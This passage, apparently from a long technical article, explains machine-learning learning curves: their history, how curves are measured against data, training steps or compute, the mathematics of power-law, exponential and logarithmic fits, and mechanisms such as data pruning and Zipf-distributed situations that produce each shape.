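# Learning curves: power-law, exponential and logarithmic models of accuracy against training effort

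## What does a learning curve plot, and against which kind of training effort?

A learning curve is a graph of how well a system performs a task against how much effort has gone into learning it. Psychologists drew the first ones for human memory, engineers later used them for factory output, and machine-learning researchers now draw them for models, which are programs that adjust their internal numbers to fit a set of examples and then make predictions about new cases. The vertical axis shows performance on those new cases. The horizontal axis shows training effort, which may mean examples, passes through the examples, time or computation. Most learning curves rise quickly and then flatten, and much of the research on them is about which formula describes the flattening.

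### Origins

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus asked whether each additional reading of a list of nonsense syllables adds as much as the one before. Ebbinghaus, the only subject, read lists of 16 syllables between 8 and 64 times, relearned them 24 hours later and measured the time saved. Up to 64 readings, the time saved grew almost in proportion to the number of readings, by about 12.7 seconds per reading for a set of six lists. Diminishing returns appeared only in trials that continued far past first mastery, where the last readings added very little. Ebbinghaus never used the phrase "learning curve"; Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the English term to 1903.

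The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction, about a fifth, each time total output doubled. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, his hypothesis was about the average labour over all the aeroplanes built so far. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) writes that an engineer planning to train a large language model today uses "Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft". Tokens are the fragments of text that the model processes.

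The term "learning curve" came into use for learning machines in the late 1950s. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated learning curves for an early artificial neural network, plotting the probability of a correct response against the number of training stimuli. One curve covered stimuli the machine had already processed, and another covered new stimuli of the same kinds, such as squares and circles. Both curves approached the same limit when the classes differed, but when the stimuli were random dots with arbitrary labels, performance on new ones stayed at chance. Viering and Loog class Rosenblatt's plots as records of training, though the curve for new stimuli is close to a learning curve in the modern sense.

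### Performance on unseen data

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right, and error is the share it gets wrong. Loss is a more general penalty for a single prediction. Under zero-one loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average penalty equals the error rate. Language models and many classifiers use log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. If a two-way classifier raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.9, its log loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11 but its accuracy stays the same. A loss curve can therefore keep improving while the accuracy curve is flat.

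Researchers want to know a model's risk, which is its average loss over every case that might come up. Nobody has the full distribution of cases, so they estimate the risk on data that they keep out of training. They usually split a dataset into training data, which the algorithm uses to fit the model; validation data, which they use to compare settings or decide when to stop; and test data, which they save for a final estimate because data that has guided a choice no longer counts as unseen. Leaks from the test data are easy to miss. In *LCDB 1.1*, which introduces a large database of learning curves, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) point out that the previous version filled in missing values using the whole dataset, including the test cases.

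Any one training set may be lucky or unlucky, so the standard definition averages over all the training sets that chance might have produced. For a learning algorithm $A$ and $n$ training examples, Viering and Loog write the expected learning curve as

$$\bar R_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n \sim P^n}\left[R(A(S_n))\right]$$

Here $S_n$ is a random set of $n$ examples from the distribution $P$, $A(S_n)$ is the model the algorithm produces from it, $R$ is the model's risk, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) also averages over randomness inside the algorithm, such as a neural network's random starting values.

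In practice, people repeat the experiment and take the mean. Yan and colleagues use 25 random splits for each point and space the training sizes geometrically, with eight to every doubling (16, 18, 20, 21, 23 and so on). Novikov warns that a plateau in a mean curve can be an artefact of combining different curves. The best model settings often change with the amount of data, so Viering and Loog advise tuning again at every training size. Otherwise the curve reflects both the benefit of more data and how well the fixed settings happen to suit each size.

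### Three curves with one name

Suppose someone trains a fresh model on 1,000 examples, another on 2,000 and another on 4,000, and tests each. The result is a dataset-size curve. A training-run curve follows a single model on a single dataset, with a test after every step (one update of the model's internal numbers, its parameters) or every epoch (one full pass through the training data). A scaling law describes performance as the model, the data and the amount of computation all grow. Terminology varies a good deal:

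| Curve | What grows | What stays fixed | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-size curve | Training examples | The learning algorithm | Observation curve (Mohr and van Rijn); sample-wise curve (Yan and colleagues) |
| Training-run curve | Steps, epochs or time | The dataset and the model's size | Iteration curve (Mohr and van Rijn); training curve (Viering and Loog); optimization curve (Novikov) |
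| Scaling law | Compute, with model and data growing together | The general design of the model | Often just "learning curve" |

The dataset-size and training-run curves look alike, but Mohr and van Rijn explain why they differ in meaning. More epochs let the algorithm revisit the same examples, while a larger dataset gives it new information. For algorithms that stop when progress stops, the end of the training-run curve for $s$ examples is the point at $s$ on the dataset-size curve. So if a run on 10,000 images has levelled off at 80% accuracy, a further hundred epochs will probably achieve nothing. Another 10,000 images might help a great deal, but the flat curve is no evidence either way.

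Many neural-network papers also use "learning curve" for a plot of loss on the training data. This plot shows how well the model fits the examples it was trained on, and the loss can keep falling while performance on unseen data gets worse.

Scaling laws arose because extra data does little for a model that is too small to use it. Viering and Loog report that Kaplan and colleagues, in a 2020 study of language models, found a regular dataset-size curve only when they increased model size and computation along with the data. The pattern disappeared when either was too small. Novikov writes the loss as a function of model size $M$, data $D$ and compute $R$, which are related by $R \approx 6MD$. Doubling both the model size and the data therefore takes about four times the compute.

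### Ceiling, slope and curvature

The ceiling is the accuracy that a curve approaches with unlimited effort, and the matching limit for error is the floor. Ceilings below 100% have two sources. Some cases are unpredictable from the available information, and no model can beat the resulting minimum, known as the Bayes risk. The chosen type of model may also be too simple to express the true pattern, which adds what statisticians call approximation error. Neither shrinks with more data. The gap between the present accuracy and the ceiling is the excess error, and it is the part that training can remove. (Novikov measures excess risk from the Bayes risk, and so counts approximation error too.)

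Suppose a model reaches 70% accuracy with 1,000 examples, 80% with 2,000, 85% with 3,000 and 87.5% with 4,000, and its ceiling is 90%. Its excess error, the gap between its accuracy and the ceiling, is 20 points, then 10, 5 and 2.5. The slope of the curve is the marginal return, the accuracy gained from one more unit of effort. Here it is 10 points for the second thousand examples, 5 for the third and 2.5 for the fourth.

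An accuracy curve is monotone if more effort never lowers accuracy, and concave if the marginal return on effort never rises. The example curve climbs steeply from the lower left and flattens towards a horizontal line at 90%. Its error curve is the same shape upside down. It drops steeply from 30% and flattens towards 10%, which makes it convex. Error is 100% minus accuracy, so the error curve is convex exactly when the accuracy curve is concave.

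A straight line drawn between two points on a curve can be used to test for curvature, because a concave curve never falls below such a line. Between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, the line passes through 77.5% at the halfway mark, and the actual accuracy there is 80%. Yan and colleagues apply the reverse test to error curves, checking whether the error rises above the line, for every set of three training sizes they measured.

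Monotone and concave are independent properties. Accuracy that rises, peaks and then falls faster and faster is concave but not monotone, while accuracy that stays flat and then jumps is monotone but not concave. Yan and colleagues call an error curve well-behaved only if it is both monotone and convex, and ill-behaved otherwise. Viering and Loog require only that it be monotone, so the two groups can classify the same curve differently.

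### "Exponential" against what?

People often describe a learning curve as exponential, meaning that the excess error shrinks by the same fraction with each unit of effort, or as a power law, meaning that the excess error is proportional to effort raised to a negative power. Neither description has content until the horizontal axis has a name. A later chapter of Ebbinghaus's *Memory* supplies a real example. On six successive days Ebbinghaus relearned nine lists of 12 syllables to the point of one correct recital:

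| Day | Repetitions needed | Ratio to the day before | Repetitions spent on earlier days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 109 | 0.69 | 158 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.69 | 267 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.75 | 342 |
| 5 | 37 | 0.66 | 398 |
| 6 | 31 | 0.84 | 435 |

Plotted against days, the first five figures shrink by roughly 30% a day, which is close to an exponential with diminishing returns. Plotted against repetitions already spent, the same five figures lie almost on a straight line: every repetition saved about 0.3 of a repetition later on, and the line misses none of the five by more than two. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the work needed falls by 30% a day, and the learner does exactly the work needed, then the saving and the work shrink together and the return per repetition is constant. So even the claim that returns diminish depends on the axis. (The sixth day falls off the line,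 and some forgetting went on between sessions, so the figures are a demonstration about axes and poor evidence about memory.)

A learning curve that is exponential in time is a power law in effort if effort grows by a constant factor each period. If a team doubles its dataset every year and its excess error halves every year, the excess error falls exponentially with time but follows a power law in dataset size, proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. In general, if excess error falls as $e^{-bt}$ over time $t$ while the dataset grows as $e^{gt}$, then excess error is proportional to $n^{-b/g}$. Sahal pointed out the same identity for production costs in 1979, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Our World in Data plots the price of solar panels against the total amount installed, whereas Moore's law, the regular doubling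 of the transistors on a chip, is plotted against calendar time. When output grows smoothly, the two kinds of plot give similar forecasts and are hard to tell apart.

Even within one family of curves, the exponent depends on which measure of effort is on the axis. Suppose excess error falls as $D^{-0.4}$ while model size grows in proportion to data. Compute then grows as $D^2$, so excess error falls as $R^{-0.2}$ against compute. Someone who applies the first exponent to compute will expect a tenfold increase in compute to cut excess error by 60%, when it would actually cut it by 37%.

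### Linear and logarithmic axes

A logarithmic axis spaces values by their ratio, not by their difference as a linear axis does, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 examples is as wide as the step from 1 million to 2 million. Log axes suit learning curves because training sizes often span several orders of magnitude, and a linear axis can hide small but real gains at large training sizes.

Each family of curves is straight on a different plot. An exponential curve is straight when excess error is on a log axis and effort is on a linear one. A logarithmic curve, in which accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of effort, is straight when accuracy is on a linear axis and effort is on a log one. Both plots are called "semi-log". A power law is straight on a log-log plot of excess error against effort, and its slope there is the exponent. Excess error is the error minus its floor. Without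 that subtraction, a curve whose error equals 5% plus an exact power law bends and levels off on a log-log plot.

Straightness can be checked on a log effort axis, but curvature has to be judged on a linear one. The example with the 90% ceiling is exponential, and its excess error halves every 1,000 examples. Extended backwards, the curve passes through about 53% at 125 examples, 56% at 250 and 62% at 500. Successive doublings from 125 examples therefore add about 3, 5, 8, 10, 7.5 and 2 points. On a log axis the curve looks S-shaped, with an early acceleration, even though each additional example adds less than the one before it.

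### Why people fit formulas

A learning curve can be measured only as far as the training budget allows, but the useful questions usually concern greater effort. A fitted formula can predict accuracy beyond the measured range (extrapolation) as well as between the measured points (interpolation). Mohr and van Rijn sort the decisions these predictions support into three groups. Data acquisition means choosing how many more examples to collect or label. If the example curve continues as it began, a fifth thousand examples will add 1.25 points, and the team can compare that gain with the cost of labelling them. Early stopping ends a training run when further steps promise no improvement, or when performance on validation data starts to decline. Early discarding drops a candidate model partway through a comparison, once its curve suggests that it is unlikely to match the best candidate.

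Ranking methods on a small sample can favor the wrong one for large samples if their learning curves cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison by Perlich and colleagues of logistic regression, a simple linear method, and decision trees, which are more flexible. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and decision trees ahead on large ones.

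## How do the three curve families differ, and what makes all of them concave?

Most work on fitting learning curves relies on three formulas. Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021), in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*, trained four kinds of algorithm on 130 datasets and fitted each resulting curve with a power law, an exponential and a logarithm. For accuracy $f$ after $n$ units of training effort, the formulas are

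$$\text{power law: } f(n)=A-b\,n^{-c}$$

$$\text{exponential: } f(n)=A-b\,e^{-cn}$$

$$\text{logarithm: } f(n)=a+b\ln n$$

In the power law and the exponential, $A$ is the ceiling and the term after the minus sign is the excess error. The constant $b$ is the excess error at $n=1$ for the power law and at $n=0$, before any training, for the exponential. The constant $c$ sets how fast the excess error shrinks. The logarithm has no ceiling; its $a$ is the accuracy at $n=1$, and its $b$ sets how fast accuracy climbs. For a curve that rises, $b$ and $c$ are positive.

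### Slope and curvature

The first derivative of each formula is the marginal return, and the second derivative is the rate at which the marginal return changes.

| | Power law | Exponential | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal return | $bc\,n^{-c-1}$ | $bc\,e^{-cn}$ | $b/n$ |
| Second derivative | $-bc(c+1)\,n^{-c-2}$ | $-bc^2e^{-cn}$ | $-b/n^2$ |
| Effect of doubling $n$ on accuracy | Excess error is multiplied by $2^{-c}$ | Excess error, as a fraction of $b$, is squared | Accuracy rises by $b\ln 2$ |
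| Effect of doubling $n$ on marginal return | Multiplied by $2^{-(1+c)}$ | Multiplied by $e^{-cn}$ | Halved |

Every factor in the first row is positive, so all three curves rise. Every entry in the second row is negative for all positive $n$, $b$ and $c$, so the marginal return always falls and all three curves are concave. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a real curve is concave, since the fitted formula would be concave whatever the data looked like.

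A curve that is always concave fits poorly when the data are partly convex. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) rejects a power law for benchmark accuracy against training compute for this reason. Accuracy on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a short scene) was convex at low compute and concave only at higher compute. The paper instead models the logarithm of accuracy as a power law, which allows an S-shaped accuracy curve.

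The doubling rules follow from the formulas. For the power law, $b(2n)^{-c}=2^{-c}\times b\,n^{-c}$, so each doubling of $n$ removes the same share of the excess error. Wright's aeroplane costs fell by a fifth with each doubling of output, which corresponds to $c\approx0.32$ and a floor of zero. For the exponential, $e^{-2cn}=(e^{-cn})^2$, so doubling $n$ squares the fraction of the starting excess error that remains. If the first thousand examples leave half of it, two thousand leave a quarter, four thousand a sixteenth and eight thousand 1/256.

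The exponential and the power law also differ in how much effort it takes to halve the excess error. Under an exponential, it takes a fixed amount, $\ln 2/c$ more units, at any point on the curve. Under a power law, total effort must grow by a fixed multiple, $2^{1/c}$, which is 4 when $c=0.5$ and 1,024 when $c=0.1$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the power law for loss as a floor plus $AC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ may be model size, data or compute. It notes that $\alpha$ is small in many language-model experiments, so large multiples of compute reduce loss only modestly. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute removes about 21% of the excess loss.

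### The marginal return as a function of the remaining gap

Novikov classifies learning curves by how the marginal return depends on the remaining excess error $E$, rather than on the effort spent. For the exponential, the marginal return is $cE$. For the power law, it is proportional to $E^{1+1/c}$, so it falls faster as the error shrinks. When $c=0.5$, the power-law return is proportional to $E^3$, so halving the excess error cuts the return on the next example to an eighth of its previous value, compared with half for the exponential.

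If the marginal return depends only on the gap and shrinks as the gap shrinks, the curve is concave, because every gain reduces the returns that come after it. The logistic curve, also on Novikov's list, is not concave. Its marginal return is proportional to the gap multiplied by the learning already achieved, so it starts small, peaks halfway and then falls, giving an S-shape.

The logarithmic curve has no ceiling and so no gap below it, but its marginal return is similarly related to its accuracy. If each doubling of the number of training examples adds 5 points of accuracy, the return on the next example halves with every 5 points gained.

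### One family of slopes

The power law and the logarithm are closer relatives than they look, because both marginal returns are powers of $n$. Suppose that the marginal return is $\beta n^{k-1}$, with $\beta$ positive. Adding up these returns from $n=1$ gives

$$f(n)=a+\beta\,\frac{n^k-1}{k}\quad(k\neq0),\qquad f(n)=a+\beta\ln n\quad(k=0)$$

Statisticians call $(n^k-1)/k$ the Box–Cox transformation. Its limit as $k$ approaches zero is $\ln n$, because $n^k=e^{k\ln n}$, which is close to $1+k\ln n$ when $k$ is small. Multiplying the fraction by a positive $\beta$ gives a curve with second derivative $\beta(k-1)n^{k-2}$. This is negative, and the curve is therefore concave, exactly when $k$ is below 1.

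- With $k$ below 0, the curve saturates. It is the power law with $c=-k$, and its ceiling is $a+\beta/c$.
- With $k=0$, it is the logarithm.
- With $k$ between 0 and 1, accuracy grows without limit, though ever more slowly. A square-root curve is the case $k=0.5$.
- With $k=1$ the curve is a straight line, and above 1 it is convex.

When a curve's slope is proportional to $n^{k-1}$, each doubling of effort adds $2^k$ times as much accuracy as the doubling before it. This ratio is 1 for the logarithm, 0.71 for a saturating power law with $c=0.5$, and 1.41 for the square root. The exponential does not belong to this family because its slope eventually drops faster than any power of $n$.

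People use the name "power law" for both the saturating curve and the one that grows without limit. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) uses a single formula that covers both, $\theta_1n^{\theta_2}+\theta_3$. The curve levels off at $\theta_3$ if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are negative, and it has no ceiling if both are positive.

Growth without limit can be reasonable for quantities that are not percentages. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fits a rising power law, $aC^k$, to the lookahead of language models (roughly, how many steps ahead a model can reason without writing them down) as training compute $C$ grows. A saturating exponential fitted better on every model in the paper. However, the saturating formula approaches $aC^k$ when one of its constants grows large, so it can match any fit the power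 law achieves, and only the size of its advantage is informative.

### Accuracy cannot pass 100%

A logarithm with a positive $b$ eventually exceeds any level. If a model at 70% gains 5 points per doubling, the formula gives 100% after six doublings and 105% after seven. Viering and Loog point out that any formula that grows without limit must eventually fit a bounded measure arbitrarily badly. In *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation*, Kolachina, Cancedda and colleagues (2012) excluded the logarithm before fitting any curves. They scored translation systems with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations that cannot exceed 1, and considered only formulas that were increasing, concave and bounded.

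Because of this objection, the logarithm can't describe the whole curve, but it can still describe part of it well, even over several doublings of training effort.

The power law's ceiling $A$ can also exceed 100%, so whoever fits the curve has to impose that limit separately. Suppose a model at 70% gains 5 points from one doubling of training effort and 4.5 from the next. Under a power law, each gain is then 0.9 times the previous one, so these and all later doublings together add $5/(1-0.9)=50$ points, which puts the ceiling at 120%. To keep the ceiling within 100%, the second gain would have to be about 4.2 points or less.

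Both the logarithm and the plain power law fall towards minus infinity as $n$ approaches zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives this as one reason why researchers usually fit power laws only beyond some minimum amount of compute. The exponential stays finite and equals $A-b$ at $n=0$.

### Longer formulas

*LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of Yan and colleagues' database, collects 16 formulas from the literature. One is a straight line, one is a horizontal line, and the rest are versions or extensions of the three families. The table gives them in a common notation, and its last column assumes constants that make accuracy rise.

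| Name | Formula | With unlimited effort | Concave accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| POW2 | error $=a\,n^{-b}$ | Error reaches 0 | Always |
| POW3 | $a-b\,n^{-c}$ | Ceiling $a$ | Always |
| POW4 | $a-b(d+n)^{-c}$ | Ceiling $a$ | Always |
| EXP2 | error $=a\,e^{-bn}$ | Error reaches 0 | Always |
| EXP3 | $c-a\,e^{-bn}$ | Ceiling $c$ | Always |
| EXPD3 | $c-(c-a)e^{-bn}$ | Ceiling $c$ | Always |
| EXPP3 | $c-\exp((n-b)^a)$, $a$ negative | Ceiling $c-1$ | Always |
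| EXP4 | $c-\exp(-an^d+b)$ | Ceiling $c$ | When $d\le1$ |
| WBL4 | $c-b\exp(-an^d)$ | Ceiling $c$ | When $d\le1$ |
| MMF4 | $(ab+cn^d)/(b+n^d)$ | Ceiling $c$ | When $d\le1$ |
| LOGPOW3 | $a/((ne^{-b})^c+1)$, $c$ negative | Ceiling $a$ | When $c\ge-1$ |
| LOG2 | $a+b\ln n$ | No ceiling | Always |
| ILOG2 | $c-a/\ln n$ | Ceiling $c$ | Always, for $n>1$ |
| VAP3 | error $=\exp(a+b/n+c\ln n)$, $c$ negative | Error reaches 0 | When $b\ge0$ |

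In the two-parameter forms POW2 and EXP2, error approaches zero as training data grows. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, used POW2 to project how much data a decision tree would need to reach an acceptable error rate. A third parameter adds a non-zero error floor, which Viering and Loog consider close to a necessity for any challenging real problem.

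Some rows describe the same curves under two names. EXPD3 is EXP3 with the starting accuracy as a separate parameter. Yet the two had average ranks of 8.18 and 8.75 (lower is better) in extrapolation tests by Mohr and colleagues. The difference must come from the numerical fitting, which Mohr and colleagues report caused several problems. Small differences in rank between other formulas may have the same cause.

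POW4 adds a shift $d$ to the effort axis, as if the learner had already received $d$ examples before the count began. This gives the curve a finite starting point. It also connects the power law to the exponential. With $B=bd^{-c}$ for the excess error at the start, POW4 becomes

$$f(n)=a-B\left(1+\frac{n}{d}\right)^{-c}$$

If $c$ and $d$ grow with their ratio $c/d$ fixed at $\gamma$, POW4 approaches $a-Be^{-\gamma n}$. A POW4 fit with a very large shift and a very large exponent is therefore nearly identical to an exponential. The second derivative of POW4 is $-bc(c+1)(d+n)^{-c-2}$, so the curve is always concave where it rises.

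WBL4, named after the Weibull distribution, raises $n$ to a power $d$ inside the exponential. Its second derivative has the same sign as $(d-1)-ad\,n^d$. When $d$ is 1 or less, this expression is always negative, so the curve is concave throughout. The plain exponential is the case $d=1$. When $d$ exceeds 1, the curve is convex until $n^d$ reaches $(d-1)/(ad)$ and concave afterwards. With $d=2$, returns rise over the first 39% of the climb from starting accuracy to ceiling.

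MMF4 is easier to read when rearranged as

$$f(n)=c-(c-a)\,\frac{b}{b+n^d}$$

Accuracy on the MMF4 curve starts at $a$, approaches $c$, and is halfway between them when $n^d=b$. This curve is also concave throughout if $d$ is at most 1. Otherwise it is convex for the first $(d-1)/(2d)$ of the climb, which is a quarter when $d=2$. Far along the curve, the excess error is close to $(c-a)b\,n^{-d}$, a power law with exponent $d$. MMF4 is a log-sigmoid curve, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* notes the same convergence to a power law for the sigmoid that it fits to reinforcement learning.

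A curve from a family described as concave can still bend upwards, depending on its fitted constants. Kolachina and colleagues include EXP4 among the six families that met their conditions, but it meets them only when $d \le 1$. Lucas and colleagues' list of "concave monotonic increasing" curves includes an arctangent, which is convex wherever the expression inside the arctangent is negative. Guaranteeing diminishing returns requires restricting the constants during fitting.

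### The same curves on a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, the slope is the gain per proportional increase in effort, which equals $n$ times the marginal return.

In terms of $u=\ln n$, the power law is $A-be^{-cu}$, so a power law in the number of examples is an exponential in the number of doublings. Its slope against $u$ is $bc\,n^{-c}$, which always falls as $n$ grows, so the curve stays concave on this axis. The logarithm has a constant slope $b$ and plots as a straight line. The rising power law, with $k$ between 0 and 1, has a slope proportional to $n^k$ and bends upwards, even though each extra example adds less than the last.

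Plotted against $\ln n$, the exponential has slope $bcn\,e^{-cn}$. The slope rises at first because of the factor $n$, peaks at $n=1/c$, and then falls because of the factor $e^{-cn}$. The curve is therefore S-shaped, and it is steepest when training has removed 63% of the starting excess error. POW4 with a positive shift is also S-shaped on this axis, with its steepest point at $n=d/c$.

A rising curve that bends downwards on a log axis must also be concave on a linear axis, because gains that shrink with each doubling shrink even faster per example. A curve that bends upwards on a log axis may or may not be concave on a linear axis.

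### An example with two measurements

Suppose a model reaches 70% accuracy with 1,000 training examples and 80% with 4,000, and that the power law and the exponential both have a ceiling of 90%. The excess error falls from 20 points to 10 as the training set doubles twice, adding 3,000 examples. This gives $c=0.5$ and $b\approx632$ for the power law, and $c\approx0.00023$ and $b\approx25.2$ for the exponential. The logarithm gains 5 points per doubling, so $b\approx7.2$ and $a\approx20.2$.

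| Training examples | Power law | Exponential | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50.0% | 66.2% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2,000 | 75.9% | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| 4,000 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 16,000 | 85.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| 64,000 | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

At 1,000 examples, the marginal gain per thousand examples is 10 points for the power law, 7.2 for the logarithm and 4.6 for the exponential. By 4,000 examples the order has reversed, with the power law at 1.25 points, the logarithm at 1.8 and the exponential at 2.3. At 16,000 the exponential has almost levelled off, and its gain of 0.14 points is slightly below the power law's 0.16, while the logarithm's is still 0.45. The power law gains the most early on but is the slowest to close the remaining gap later.

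Between the two measurements, the curves are hard to tell apart. At 2,000 examples, the power law and the exponential are 1.7 points apart, and the logarithm lies between them. With a test set of 1,000 items, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/1000}$, or about 1.4 points, so a single test could easily make the wrong curve look like the better fit. A test set of 10,000 items would reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points, but the measured accuracy would still depend on which training examples happened to be drawn.

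A measurement with fewer training examples would be more useful here, because the three curves are between 6 and 16 points apart at 250 examples. But real learners may not follow the same formula at such small sizes. The power law in the example gives negative accuracy below about 50 examples, while the exponential gives 65% with no training, which is impossible for a balanced two-way choice where guessing yields 50%.

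This comparison depends heavily on the assumed ceiling of 90%. If the ceiling is unknown and the measurements at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples are exactly 70%, 75% and 80%, a logarithm passes through all three points. So does an exponential with a ceiling of 83.1%, whose excess error shrinks by about 38% with every thousand examples. At 64,000 examples, the logarithm gives 100% and the exponential gives 83.1%.

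## What would make learning follow one family and not another?

A good fit helps little in choosing between the three families. Knowing how the learner improves and what examples it receives helps more. Each family follows from at least one simple mechanism, and the power law follows from several.

### A fixed share at every step

Viering and Loog trace the first provably exponential learning curve to Cover and Hart, who studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. Suppose two classes are equally common, and so far apart that every case lies closer to all members of its own class than to any member of the other. The classifier then mislabels a new case only if all $n$ training examples came from the other class, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The expected error is about 0.1% after ten examples and halves with each further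 example.

The gap between the classes is essential. Peterson gave the same classifier inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the chance of belonging to one class equals the input itself, so an input of 0.7 belongs to that class 70% of the time. The expected error is then

$$\frac13+\frac{3n+5}{2(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}$$

The error floor is 33%, and the excess error above it shrinks roughly as $1.5/n^2$, a power law in dataset size. The excess is about 1 percentage point at 10 examples and 0.014 points at 100.

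Training steps can also produce an exponential. Gradient descent, the method behind most neural-network training, repeatedly moves the parameters a short way downhill on the training loss. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as some parabola with curvature $\mu$, then the excess loss $x_t$ after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ satisfies

$$x_t\le(1-\eta\mu)^t\,x_0$$

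On the parabola, the slope at distance $\theta$ from the bottom is $\mu\theta$, so each step covers $\eta\mu\theta$, which is a fixed fraction $\eta\mu$ of the remaining distance.

Weaker assumptions give a power law. Novikov lists $1/t$ for losses that are smooth and convex but not strongly so, and $1/\sqrt t$ for losses with kinks. Noise matters too, because in practice each step uses a random part of the data. With a constant step size, the curve is still exponential but levels off at a floor proportional to the step size. Halving the step halves the floor and doubles the time needed to approach it. Shrinking the steps in proportion to $1/t$ removes the floor, but the excess loss then falls only as $1/t$. So the schedule of step sizes can by itself turn an exponential into a power law. (These results concern loss on the training data, and the loss of a neural network is not convex, so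 they are a guide to real training runs at best.)

The same system can follow an exponential against one measure of effort and a power law against another. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, each pass of recomputing the estimates of future reward shrinks their error by a fixed factor, so the error falls exponentially with computation. But it falls only as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number $n$ of real interactions, which is a power law.

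### Chosen examples instead of random ones

Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one point lies above or below it. With $n$ random points, the gap between the nearest points on either side of the threshold shrinks on average as about $2/n$. A learner that can pick its own points can halve the gap with each example by testing its middle. After twenty examples, the gap is about a tenth of the range with random points and about a millionth with chosen ones.

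In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues asked whether something similar works in data pruning, where the examples already exist and the trainer can only discard some of them. Their theory concerns a perceptron that learns from labels produced by another perceptron, the teacher. A quickly trained probe model scores each example by its margin, roughly its distance from the probe's decision boundary. The trainer keeps the examples with the smallest margins, which are the hardest, and trains a new model on only those.

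With random examples, the error in this model falls as $1/n$. If the trainer always keeps the same fraction of the pool, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, then returns to $1/n$. The exponential lasts only if the trainer keeps a smaller and smaller fraction as the pool grows, so the pool to be collected grows faster than the number of examples used in training. Pruning saves computation, but it saves labelling only if the scores do not need labels.

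The scores also have to be accurate. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Once the limit is reached, the curve is a power law again. When the pool is small, it is better to keep the easiest examples than the hardest.

Sorscher and colleagues then trained image classifiers on three standard datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set with 1,000 classes). On all three, error fell faster than a power law when the pool was large and the pruning severe. On SVHN, error was again limited from below by a power law when the probe was trained for 4 epochs, but not when it was trained for 40. On ImageNet, most of the existing scores did poorly, but the best scores, including a new one that needs no labels,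 allowed the team to discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. However, a curve that falls faster than a power law over a limited range may not go on to be exponential.

Later work on pruning has been mixed. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples one by one generally fail when they keep about 30% of the data or less. The gains should be largest in that range, so the paper concludes that such methods cannot beat the power law. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives exact error laws for keeping the easiest or hardest examples, and uses them to show when pruning helps and when more data is better.

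*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) replaces a large dataset with a small set of weighted examples. In its simulations, compressing $n$ examples to about $16\sqrt n$ doubled the power-law exponent. The theory allows compression down to $m=(\ln n)^q$ examples. If error falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ with the original examples, it falls as $e^{-\alpha m^{1/q}}$ with the compressed ones. For $q$ above 1 this is a stretched exponential, the concave kind of WBL4 curve, which falls faster than any power law but more slowly than a plain exponential.

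### Rare situations come last

Random examples become less useful because most of them repeat what the learner already knows. Novikov makes this exact with a very simple learner. The world consists of separate situations, and situation $k$ occurs with probability $p_k$. The learner masters a situation the first time it meets it and never forgets it. After $n$ random examples, the chance that it has not yet met situation $k$ is $(1-p_k)^n$, and the chance that the next case is situation $k$ is $p_k$. The unmastered share, which is the probability that the next case is one the learner has never met, is therefore

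$$x(n)=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$$

If $K$ situations are equally common, every $p_k$ is $1/K$ and the sum reduces to $(1-1/K)^n\approx e^{-n/K}$, which is exponential in the number of examples.

Now suppose the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of a situation is a power of its rank: $p_k=\zeta k^{-(1+\beta)}$, with $\beta$ positive and $\zeta$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. After $n$ examples, the learner has probably met the situations with probability well above $1/n$ and missed most of those below it. The border lies near rank $k^*=(\zeta n)^{1/(1+\beta)}$. The total probability of all the ranks beyond it is about $\zeta (k^*)^{-\beta}/\beta$, and substituting for $k^*$ gives

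$$x(n)\propto n^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

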